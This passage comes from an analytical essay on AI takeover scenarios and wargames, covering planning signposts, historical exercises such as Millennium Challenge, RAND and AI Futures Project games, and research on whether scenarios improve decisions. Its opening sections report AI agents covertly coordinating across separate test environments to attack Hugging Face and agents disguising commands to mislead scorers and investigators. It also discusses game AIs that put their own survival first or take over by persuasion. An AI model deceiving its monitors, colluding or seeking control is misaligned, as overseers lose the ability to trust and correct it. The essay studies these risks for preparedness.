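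- *A human failure.* Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, thinks that talk of an AI conspiracy distracts from OpenAI's inadequate safeguards.

The attack was therefore an ambiguous signpost for takeover. It was much clearer evidence against a smaller assumption, that agents in separate test environments cannot work together. That assumption failed whether the agents were conspiring or OpenAI had been careless. A planner who had identified it in advance could have acted without first determining what the agents were like.

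It is harder to tell whether a signpost is genuine when the AI can alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions by appearing to run one command while running another. These were small tests aimed at the scoring program, but human investigators read the same records. A good signpost for AI should therefore rest on evidence the AI cannot reach, such as records held by a different company. It also needs an independent observer. OpenAI gave the outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts, but they had only six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

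A signpost also doesn't help much if nobody has agreed what to do when it appears. Hugging Face found that it could not use the leading American models to defend itself because the US government had made their developers limit the models' cybersecurity abilities, so it turned to Chinese ones. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share security tools, though Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort.

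The electricity regulator could improve its signpost by writing the response into it. For example, if outside examiners find that any system from its supplier has used a communication channel the system's operators did not know about, engineers take over the grid within 48 hours, and the AI stays off until the examiners can explain what happened.

This works only if the engineers are ready. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to ask how soon an assumption could fail, how much warning they would get and how long their response would take. If the response takes longer than the warning allows, they should start before any signpost appears. Five weeks after the Morris worm, the United States officially started a computer emergency response team with four part-time workers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, building the wider network took until about 2005. Cotra thinks AI agents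 will probably be able, within six months, to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. If she is even roughly right, a government that waits for a clearer signpost will start too late. If she is wrong and AI progress stalls, building capacity now will have cost the government the 5 in the table's first column.

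## What do wargames add when the adversary is an AI?

A government can decide in advance that engineers will take back the electricity grid within 48 hours of a warning sign, but the minister might not give the order, or two agencies might each wait for the other to act. Planners can discover some of these problems in a wargame, where people play the roles and make the decisions.

In a **wargame**, people play opposing or differing roles and their choices determine what happens, whereas the writer of a scenario chooses for everyone. In the story of Alder, the AI that a finance ministry could not replace, an auditor reports her suspicions to a committee and nothing happens. Someone playing the auditor might take the report to a newspaper instead, and the writer would learn that the takeover depended on the auditor being unusually patient with the committee.

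A game can only produce such surprises if its organisers give up control of the plot. If the ministry switches Alder off in the first hour, nobody gets to practise handling the unpaid pensions. Most organisers therefore restrict what players can do, which affects how much anyone can learn from the result.

### Who decides what happens?

Suppose the electricity regulator wants to play out an attempt to remove an AI from the grid. It could choose among three formats:

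- *A rule-based game.* Written rules, tables and often dice settle every clash. A rule might say that engineers recover a substation if they roll a four or more on a six-sided die, which gives them a 50% chance each time.
- *Free role-play.* Players say what they are trying to do, and an **umpire** decides whether it works.
- *A tabletop exercise.* A facilitator tells everyone that the AI has locked the engineers out, then leads a discussion of what to do. The organisers wrote the crisis beforehand, so the next instalment is usually the same whatever the players decide.

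Free role-play descends from free Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), a military game that dates from after 1870. The Naval Postgraduate School describes it as a game with no rules for resolving battles, in which the umpire relies on historical precedent, experience, debate and his own judgement.

Written rules let players see what the designers assumed. Anyone who thinks 50% is too generous to the engineers can object before the first roll. But the rules may not cover a player's decision to cut the cable to the data centre, which an umpire can deal with in seconds.

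The players then depend on the game master's quick decisions. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer describes an early test of The Endgame, in which about 40 people played AI companies, governments, investors and the public over three rounds. A company could release a new model just by announcing it, and players couldn't know in advance what the game master would allow. One reader who had played similar games wished the outcomes didn't depend on how much time the game master had to think.

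Military games usually have a blue team for the organisers' own side, a red team for the opponent, and a "white cell" of umpires. The umpires need enough power to keep the game moving, but they can also use it to protect a result their superiors want.

### The fleet that came back

The US military famously demonstrated this in the summer of 2002. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the exercise of that name from interviews and the official report. The exercise lasted about three weeks, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a blue team of 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led a red team of 90, playing a country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, promised "free play" and said the red team could win.

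The blue team began with an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper expected an attack to follow, so he struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying planes that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

Kernan had real troops waiting to practise a landing but could use them only during a 36-hour period. He told the white cell to refloat the ships. The umpires then forbade the red team to shoot at the aircraft carrying the troops and ordered it to put its air defences in the open, where the blue team could easily destroy them. Van Riper stepped down as commander after six days. The blue team went on to achieve most of its aims.

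Refloating the ships was defensible, since the exercise had barely begun and the blue team used what it had learned to fend off later attacks. But senior officials said afterwards the exercise had validated all 11 military concepts they were testing. It couldn't have validated any of them, because the umpires guaranteed the blue team's victory. According to the officials' own 752-page report, the umpires had constrained the red team until "the end state was scripted".

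Van Riper had a preferred result too, because he distrusted the new concepts and wanted to expose their faults. Zenko still considers the exercise highly useful, partly because Bell took his defeat seriously and, by his own estimate, later set up at least 20 red teams. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024), the journalist Nate Jones waited eleven years for the Pentagon to declassify part of an after-action report, and thinks its findings foreshadowed the trouble American forces had in Iraq.

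Japanese umpires had made a similar mistake in a rehearsal before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) recounts that they cancelled the sinking of several Japanese carriers to avoid offending the officers who had planned the operation. In the real battle, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

A less famous exercise, held in 2001, is closer to the problem with AI. The white cell told Van Riper that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although the blue commander had never known where they were. The organisers had assumed that future sensors would find them. Designers of games about superhuman AI constantly have to make assumptions like this. An AI developer might prefer that people regain control in the game, and a campaigner that they lose it, and either could get that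 ending with a few rulings about what future technology can do.

### Two hours with a rogue AI

In Robot Insurgency, an exercise about a deadly cyberattack, RAND avoided arguments over such rulings by giving the AI no decisions to make. Each session takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. The facilitator plays the president's national security adviser, and the players speak for departments such as defence or the treasury. An expert briefs them at the start of each of the two turns. The players don't know who is behind the attack until the second turn, when they learn that it is a group of rogue AI agents, which are now taking over factories. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their earlier advice.

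The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack, and they could not both confront China and work with it against a rogue AI. They also considered that terrorists might be responsible, which would call for a broad international coalition that included China. Players therefore asked for faster ways to trace an attack and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

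Smith and colleagues also report that players wanted to shut down infected machines, but didn't know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could do it. Their ideas for fighting the AI ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Some wanted to ask civilians to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In one session, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate any of this.

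RAND published these findings in October 2025, based on four sessions with 50 players in total. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the same session. In another session, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Attribution came up in every session, regardless of who was playing, but players were bound to discuss it because RAND had written a first turn in which nobody knew who was responsible and asked how to respond to that uncertainty. The more useful finding is that players' responses to different culprits were incompatible.

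The exercise can't show whether the players' responses would work, because the AI would still have spread by the second turn even if they had isolated exactly the right data centres in the first. The AI never communicates, and the players know nothing about its motives, so some asked for a psychological analysis of it. In the second turn, they learned for certain that AI agents were to blame. But after the real attack on Hugging Face, people knew that AI agents were involved and still disagreed about whether to blame the agents or OpenAI.

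RAND has run many more of these exercises on other subjects. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players heard that China was spending $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within a year, and then that an American company said it had already got there and wanted the government's help. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who mainly feared AI itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Organisers could therefore influence the players' advice by choosing whom to invite.

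*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic that begins when an AI-designed virus escapes by accident. Players gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic and social disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players worried about AI displacing whole categories of workers. Together with Robot Insurgency, these reports cover 46 games. In RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the centre responsible for them puts its total number of games at "hundreds".

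### Letting the players race

Players have more control over events in Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to develop advanced AI. Its teams, usually four, represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game takes four or five hours, though an abbreviated version takes about three. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and "it just doesn't work". The creators also have an online version but find in-person games more instructive.

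Facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. They noticed that races between teams tended to make the world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold. Companies and governments wanted different things, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of AI development.

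These patterns are the facilitators' observations. The facilitators have seen far more games than any player, but they also helped run the games they were judging. It isn't surprising that races caused trouble in a game about the dangers of racing. The agreements are better evidence, because players chose to make them and then found out how hard they were to keep. It would help if observers who didn't know what the designers expected read transcripts of the games and independently recorded whether they saw the same patterns.

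In the AI Futures Project's wargames, one of the players acts as the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took that role in a session with about a dozen people. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls sitting opposite the US president and the president's chief of staff, while one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, which produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

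Using dice to decide whether the AI is trustworthy is a good idea. If the AI were hostile in every game, players would learn to switch it off at once and would never see what they lose by refusing help from a trustworthy one.

The team has also tried different assumptions about governments. In a session based on *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American government was competent and very worried about AI. It led an agreement to pause development, and people won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer the United States in exchange for a pause, and it couldn't persuade even partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the Americans. The game started about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time, and Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have been more aggressive.

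The two sessions suggest that anyone proposing a treaty to pause should explain what happens if the weaker country is the one that wants it. They can't establish that only the United States could arrange a pause, because there were only two of them and they differed in both their assumptions and the players' choices.

The Optimal China session also revealed an effect that a writer could easily have missed. Missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, far more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month. If missiles destroy 80 units, a month of Taiwanese production rises from 3% of the world's stock to 15%. Readers can check this reasoning without knowing how a superintelligence thinks.

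### What the AI companies are rehearsing

AI companies run exercises of their own. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's description sounds more like a tabletop exercise than a wargame.

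The opponents in these scenarios are often politicians and an angry public. The companies' planners assumed that Democrats would be stronger after the November midterm elections and would move quickly to shut down AI. They also expected Democrats to have difficulty doing so, because the economy had come to depend on building AI infrastructure and people had already downloaded powerful models that nobody could recall. According to Curi, the preparations focus mainly on educating members of Congress.

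Whatever the companies' motives, people can play these roles fairly well. A former congressional aide, for example, knows how a committee behaves after a disaster. But rehearsing a congressional hearing doesn't show an executive whether the company's engineers could stop the AI agents that caused the disaster. A regulator who hears that a company has held a "day after" exercise should ask whether it practised stopping the agents or answering questions at a hearing.

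### Can a person play a superintelligence?

Before his session, Adler recognised that an actual superintelligence could think of better plans than his. People can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat them without predicting its moves, but players in a wargame have to choose the moves. If two amateurs play chess and one pretends to be Stockfish, nobody learns anything about Stockfish from the result. The organisers could add a rule that the pretend Stockfish wins every exchange of pieces, but then they would be choosing the winner.

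Designers have dealt with this in several ways, each of which requires them to make assumptions about the AI.

| Game | Who plays the AI? | What the organisers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody; the AI follows a script | What it does, whatever the players try |
| Intelligence Rising | Usually none of the teams | What each new AI system can do |
| AI Futures Project | One player, who rolls dice for the AI's values | How fast it improves and which of its plans work |
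| The Endgame | A team of three | Which actions are within its power |

In The Endgame, players weren't sure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or people misusing powerful models. The designer of a proposed successor wants the AI's abilities to grow faster and faster until it becomes "virtually unstoppable", and thinks a game in which people and the AI start on equal terms would be unhelpful. The designer may be right about real AI, but if the rules make the AI unstoppable, its victory isn't evidence that a real AI would be unstoppable. Such a game can still teach players what the designer is worried about.

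Persuasion is especially hard to judge. In the AI Futures Project's games, an AI can take over by persuasion early on, once everyone important has an AI adviser. Not every player believes that real AIs will be so persuasive. If the AI's player says that the AI convinces the president to give it control of the army, the umpire's ruling largely decides whether the AI takes over, but the umpire has little evidence about how well a superhuman adviser could persuade a president. The ruling is much like the one about Van Riper's buried missiles.

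One reader of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggested letting an online audience play the AI together. A crowd could watch every negotiation at once and suggest far more plans than one person. This would imitate an AI's speed and its ability to do many things in parallel, but the crowd might not have better judgement than a single player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat an online team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves.

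Organisers could also let an AI play itself. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in a CIA journal, describes a platform that uses language models as players. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game that tested whether an AI could credibly play a hostile *state*, with NATO defence attachés responding to an imaginary crisis in the Arctic. Attachés can compare an AI's portrayal of a state with governments they know, but nobody can compare its portrayal of a superintelligence with a real one.

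Current AI systems might still be useful stand-ins for slightly better ones. Few people would have thought of having hundreds of isolated agents set up a message board, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. But a current AI can't show players a strategy it isn't clever enough to find. And if it had hidden goals, it would have a reason to play the role badly.

A game is more informative when the AI wins by ordinary means. If the person playing the AI loses, a cleverer AI might have won, but if that person wins by steps that sceptical experts consider feasible, a real AI with at least the same abilities could presumably win too. Van Riper's attack on the fleet was informative because it relied on missiles and speedboats. The blue team's later win was less so, because the umpires had refloated its ships and allowed it weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to have until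 well after 2007, when the exercise was set.

After an AI wins a game, organisers could remove every step of its plan that succeeded only because the umpire assumed superhuman ability. If the plan would still work, it exploits an ordinary weakness that someone can fix. If not, the takeover depends on that ability, and organisers can ask whether AI is likely to acquire it.

### What would the people do?

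Wargame organisers can study how ministers, engineers and company executives would respond to a superior mind without anyone having to imitate one. They can keep the AI simple, or script it as RAND does, and leave the decisions to people who hold those jobs. An electricity regulator could tell its staff one morning that the AI running the grid has failed an outside examination, and see whether engineers can take over within 48 hours. It might discover that nobody on duty has the authority to disconnect the AI, or that the engineers' passwords expired two years ago.

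A game could also test an essential assumption in the story of Alder, that the ministers give up after pensions go unpaid for nine days. The writer invented that number. Former ministers who faced increasingly angry calls from people playing pensioners might give up after three days, or find another way to pay. The AI doesn't have to be clever, because it only has to refuse. The players would know that no pensioner was really going hungry, so they might hold out longer than real ministers would. But there is some evidence that role-play helps people predict decisions in conflicts, and it is relevant here because people make the decisions being tested.

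Organisers can learn more by changing one thing and playing again. RAND plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with improvements such as a rapid way to trace the attack, to see which of them help. Finding out would take many sessions, because a few groups can differ by chance. Suppose four groups have the tracing tool and four do not, and three groups with the tool choose to cooperate with China but only one without it does. If the tool made no difference and four of the eight groups were going to cooperate anyway, 17 of the 70 ways to choose which groups get the tool, or about 24%, would give a result at least this favourable to it. With 20 groups of each kind and the same proportions, the probability of such a result falls to about 0.2%.

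Forty sessions are feasible when each takes two hours. RAND played its 26 economic and social games in about 14 months, while the facilitators of Intelligence Rising needed four years for 43 longer ones.

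## Do scenarios and wargames improve decisions?

Forty sessions of Robot Insurgency could show whether a faster way to trace an attack changes what players advise, but not whether the players do their real jobs better afterwards. Testing that requires comparing people who took part in an exercise with similar people who didn't, and then deciding what counts as a better decision. The second step is especially hard because how a decision turns out also depends on luck.

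The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies that evaluate scenario planning in public bodies and companies. But *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on whether the method influences managers' judgement, and all three used students.

### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

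Two of the three experiments measured confidence and got opposite results. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had business students choose a strategic problem and forecast related quantities, such as market share, with a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, so they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities fifty years ahead, such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who had used scenarios were more confident than a control group that hadn't.

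Phadnis and colleagues suggest two explanations: only the second experiment had a control group, and the business students knew more about their subject. A scenario may show a student who knows an industry what she has overlooked, but it may give someone who has never thought about Chicago's murder rate their first reason to believe anything about it. Many readers of AI takeover stories are probably closer to the second case.

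Schoemaker thought that scenarios work by using one bias against another. Tversky and Kahneman found that detail makes a story seem more likely than it should, so a detailed story about a different future can reduce people's overconfidence that things will stay as they are. But the two errors may not cancel out. If a manager is 95% sure that things will stay the same but should be 80% sure, the exercise might leave them 80% sure or only 50% sure.

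The third experiment was more encouraging. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain rather than a loss. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just worked through an elaborate procedure may tend to think it helped.

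### Experts who changed their minds

Phadnis and colleagues then tested the method on experts. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies, in which executives, planners and consultants judged possible investments, such as ports and highways, over the next 30 years. Each expert first recorded their recommendations and, in two of the workshops, their confidence in them. The experts worked through a single scenario in small groups in the morning, then heard in the afternoon how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

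By the end of the day, 55% of the judgements had changed at a state transport department and nearly 70% at an ocean port. But average confidence at the port barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%, because the experts had become surer about some investments and less sure about others.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. Before seeing the scenarios, they chose to commit to specific projects, the least flexible option, 65% of the time. Afterwards they chose it 50% of the time, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

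This study is the best evidence that scenarios change experts' recommendations, but it has several weaknesses. It had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have done as much. The experts were not accountable for their advice. The statistical test also treated all 351 answers as independent, although the same 27 people gave them, so the result is less certain than it looks. Schoemaker and Phadnis later cited the study as a case in which scenarios led experts towards flexible approaches, without mentioning that half of the final recommendations were still for the least flexible approach. Flexibility is also not always better. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the experts may have thought American roads were in such poor condition that the agency should start building at once.

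After working through one scenario in the morning session, the port's experts tended to move towards investments that suited it. When they changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if their group considered it useful in its scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if their group considered it wasteful. The comparison is partly circular, since the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. Even so, an official who spends a day with *AI 2027* and no other scenario may come away favouring policies that suit a race in 2027.

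Experts who started out completely certain changed about 36% of their judgements after one scenario, compared with roughly 70% for everyone else. Some of that gap arises because people who are already certain can't become any surer. Even so, a one-afternoon AI exercise probably won't change the mind of a minister or campaigner who is already certain about whether AI will take over.

### When the probabilities add up to 158%

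The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked experts' political forecasts for almost 20 years, found that scenario exercises could make their judgement worse. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of his book, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. At first their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into many branches, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of ill feeling, and asked for the probability of each. The average total rose to 158%.

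The experts Tetlock called foxes did worst, with an average total of 209%. Foxes draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, and they were normally better forecasters than the hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. Their willingness to take each new story seriously seems to have misled them here.

Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% doesn't undo the distortion caused by the exercise. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. After the exercise, the probabilities she assigns to the routes to a break-up total 70%, and those for staying together total 88%. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but leaves the chance of a break-up at 44%. When Tetlock's foxes adjusted their probabilities this way, they didn't return to their original answers, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

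The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2006, concluded that scenario consultants are overconfident about the remedy they sell for overconfidence. He notes that the exercises, one about Canada and another about Japan's economy, led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. That is weaker evidence than the probabilities adding up to 158%, which is a mistake whatever happened to Canada. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by little more than one percentage point, so an expert who raised the chance of a break-up may not have been foolish.

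Many scenario planners would also object that Tetlock misused their method, since they never ask how likely each branch of a scenario is. But readers may estimate this anyway, and reading four detailed takeover stories alongside one brief story in which people stay in control could inflate their estimate of the chance of a takeover.

Tetlock later helped test training that might prevent the problem. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to receive no training, scenario training or probability training before they forecast world events. The training took about 45 minutes. The scenario version taught people to imagine more futures but also warned them against probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The probability version taught them to look at how often similar events had happened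 and to average several estimates.

Scenario training improved forecasters' accuracy, but probability training improved it more. In the first week of a question, forecasters working alone had an average error score of 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training in the tournament's second year. Because scenario training combined several lessons, it is unclear whether imagining futures helped or only the warning included in the training did. The questions also stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasting that far ahead is much easier than forecasting 2040.

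Scenarios can do harm when people already have good data. *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* describes an experiment in which some people forecast demand for a product from past sales alone, while others also received scenarios about the product's prospects. The scenarios could make both the forecasts and the production decisions worse. AI takeover has no comparable historical data, so this finding matters more for the parts of a takeover story that do, such as the cost of computing power. For those parts, forecasters should probably start with the trend and be suspicious of the story.

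### Do companies that look ahead do better?

Companies publish their profits, so researchers can study whether scenario planning improves results, not just judgement. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may be more likely to pay for scenario planning.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, dealt with part of this problem by measuring foresight before performance. In 2008 they assessed whether large companies' methods of looking ahead matched how uncertain their surroundings were, and in 2015 they examined the same companies' results. The well-prepared companies were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown by 200% more. Profits in 2015 can't have paid for a foresight team in 2008,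 but good managers could easily have produced both the foresight team and the later results, without one causing the other. The measure of foresight also covered much more than scenarios.

A study of this kind can also miss companies that disappear. Suppose foresight encourages bold bets, so that half of the firms using it grow by 40% and the other half go bankrupt, while firms without it all grow by 10%. A researcher who measures only the survivors years later will report 40% growth for firms with foresight and 10% for those without. With the bankrupt firms included, the firms with foresight lost 30% on average. Nothing suggests that this happened in Rohrbeck and Kum's sample, but a study based on surviving firms can't rule it out.

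Case studies show more clearly what firms did with their scenarios, though the people who write them often worked on the projects. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical producer they call Alchemy, which tested its Asia-Pacific supply chain against four scenarios around 2011. By mid-2014, initiatives that suited most scenarios were advancing smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. They also describe a city water utility whose operational managers didn't know what to do with the scenarios they received. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people wanted to take part.

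Regulators who require scenarios may get only paperwork. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of public reports by 24 large Australian companies on how climate change could affect them. Many of the companies treated the exercise as "box-ticking", and only some reported concrete changes to their investments or risk management. A government that required AI developers to publish takeover scenarios could expect much the same unless it also asked what each company had changed as a result.

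A rejected scenario can still have some influence. After the leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center dismissed scenarios that allowed for commercial spaceflight, people there kept discussing one of the ideas, that the centre could link NASA with commercial and international partners. The centre later formed such alliances and created the post of chief technologist. The scenarios may have prepared people for these changes, but the growth of commercial spaceflight also prepared them and would have forced the centre to adapt anyway.

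### Role-play and the limits of thinking alone

Role-play research has produced more striking results than scenario research, although it measures whether people can predict decisions rather than whether they make better ones. The New Zealand researcher Kesten Green gave people descriptions of real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, and asked them to choose from a list what the parties had decided. Some people gave their opinion. Others played the parties and negotiated until they reached a decision, which Green counted as their forecast. Green published a first comparison of the two methods in 2002 and a second, with J. Scott Armstrong, in 2011.

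| How people made the forecast | Conflicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 6 (2002) | 28% |
| Game theorists | 6 (2002) | 37% |
| Groups playing the roles | 6 (2002) | 64% |
| Individuals imagining each party's position | 9 (2011) | 31% to 33% |
| Groups playing the roles | 9 (2011) | 60% |

Guessing at random would have been right about 28% of the time. The fourth row is the most troubling for writers of takeover stories. Green and Armstrong asked people to put themselves in each party's position, as negotiators often advise, and it hardly helped. Naval postgraduate students did no better at it than undergraduates. Apparently, it takes several people reacting to one another to discover how several parties will react, because one person can't work it out alone. Someone who writes alone about how Washington, Beijing and an AI company would respond to a rogue AI is using the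 method that did little better than chance.

Still, although hundreds of people took part, the results rest on only six or nine conflicts, so one or two unusual ones could change the averages a good deal. Green and Armstrong also favoured role-play before they ran the later tests. Their participants chose from a short list of outcomes, but nobody can be sure that such a list would include what a government would do about an AI takeover. Role-play is most promising for narrower questions, such as whether a minister would approve shutting down a data centre. There is no comparable evidence that people can predict an AI's decisions by playing its part.

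### Britain rehearses a pandemic

Britain's preparations for a pandemic show how little a good rehearsal may achieve. In October 2016, when influenza was at the top of the national risk register, more than 950 people from ministries, the health service and local emergency bodies spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic already in its seventh week.

The report on the exercise concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It raised doubts, for example, about whether care homes and other social services could cope if hospitals sent patients to them. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had completed eight of the report's 22 detailed recommendations. Officials had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The government did not publish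 the report until October 2020, so outsiders had little chance to ask about the 14 unfinished recommendations.

Heather Hallett's public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic reported in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. It was mostly a plan for coping with the effects of a disease that would spread whatever the government did, and included little on how to stop one. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers had to improvise a lockdown.

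Britain had also rehearsed a scenario much closer to Covid-19. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants discussed protective equipment and contact tracing, and asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. Little of this reached national planning. The additional scenario made no difference because nobody was responsible for acting on it.

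Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, prompt publication of its findings, and a bigger role for outsiders who challenge official thinking. Britain has made some progress. According to Mengesha and colleagues, its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team challenged it. But they report that the national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. An official who doubts that AI takeover is possible could therefore keep it out of the assessment.

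### Did Mont Fleur change South Africa?

Advocates of scenario planning often mention Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch where 22 prominent South Africans met in 1991 and 1992 to discuss the country's future after apartheid. They came from rival political movements, business and universities, and Adam Kahane of Shell led the discussions. The group wrote four scenarios. In "Ostrich" the white government avoided a real settlement, and in "Lame Duck" a weak transitional government achieved little. In "Icarus" a popular new government spent too much and the economy crashed. "Flight of the Flamingos" described slow growth that benefited everyone.

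Admirers of the Icarus scenario believe it helped persuade the African National Congress to be careful with public money. This is plausible, since one of the participants, Trevor Manuel, later became finance minister and ran a cautious budget. But foreign lenders and investors were also urging caution, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had discredited the main alternative.

Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, question whether the Mont Fleur exercise brought lasting benefits to most South Africans. They cite the country's fall in an international corruption ranking and its place in a happiness ranking, 105th out of 156. These rankings are poor measures of the effects of workshops held more than two decades earlier. South Africa might have done worse without Mont Fleur, and there is no way to test that. The same problem undermines the admirers' case, so Mont Fleur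 is weak evidence for either side.

Cairns and Wright cite a review of 23 exercises conducted between 2003 and 2014 with the communities affected. The reviewers found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two. The other 21 may also have had lasting effects, since researchers seldom return to check. Cairns and Wright say that finding out would require examining a broad sample of projects a decade or more after they ended.

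### Nobody has tested the AI exercises

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether AI scenarios or games change participants' later decisions. The evidence is mostly personal accounts, such as Steven Adler's description of how a crisis simulation changed his thinking about AI risk. RAND asks its players to look back on their advice, but doesn't compare them with officials who spent the same two hours reading a briefing. The AI Futures Project says that writing *AI 2040: Plan A* changed its own policy priorities, but its members had chosen to spend months on the story. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot rated what governments would need in a crisis, but did not examine whether any government changed its plans.

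A test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could recruit officials responsible for critical services, randomly assign half to play Robot Insurgency, and give the rest a two-hour briefing with the same facts. Everyone would divide an imaginary budget before and after, and give probabilities for several outcomes so that researchers could see whether the probabilities added up to more than 100%. Six months later, researchers would check what each official had done.

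If 30% of officials would normally arrange a rehearsal of manual control after a briefing, and the game raised that to 50%, a study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because people who play in the same session influence one another. Recruiting enough people is feasible, since RAND drew 119 participants to the ten sessions of a single exercise. The follow-up would be expensive but worth paying for, because officials who leave a game convinced that AI could seize the electricity grid may still not have had the engineers' outdated passwords changed six months later.

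## When is "it is only a scenario" a fair defence?

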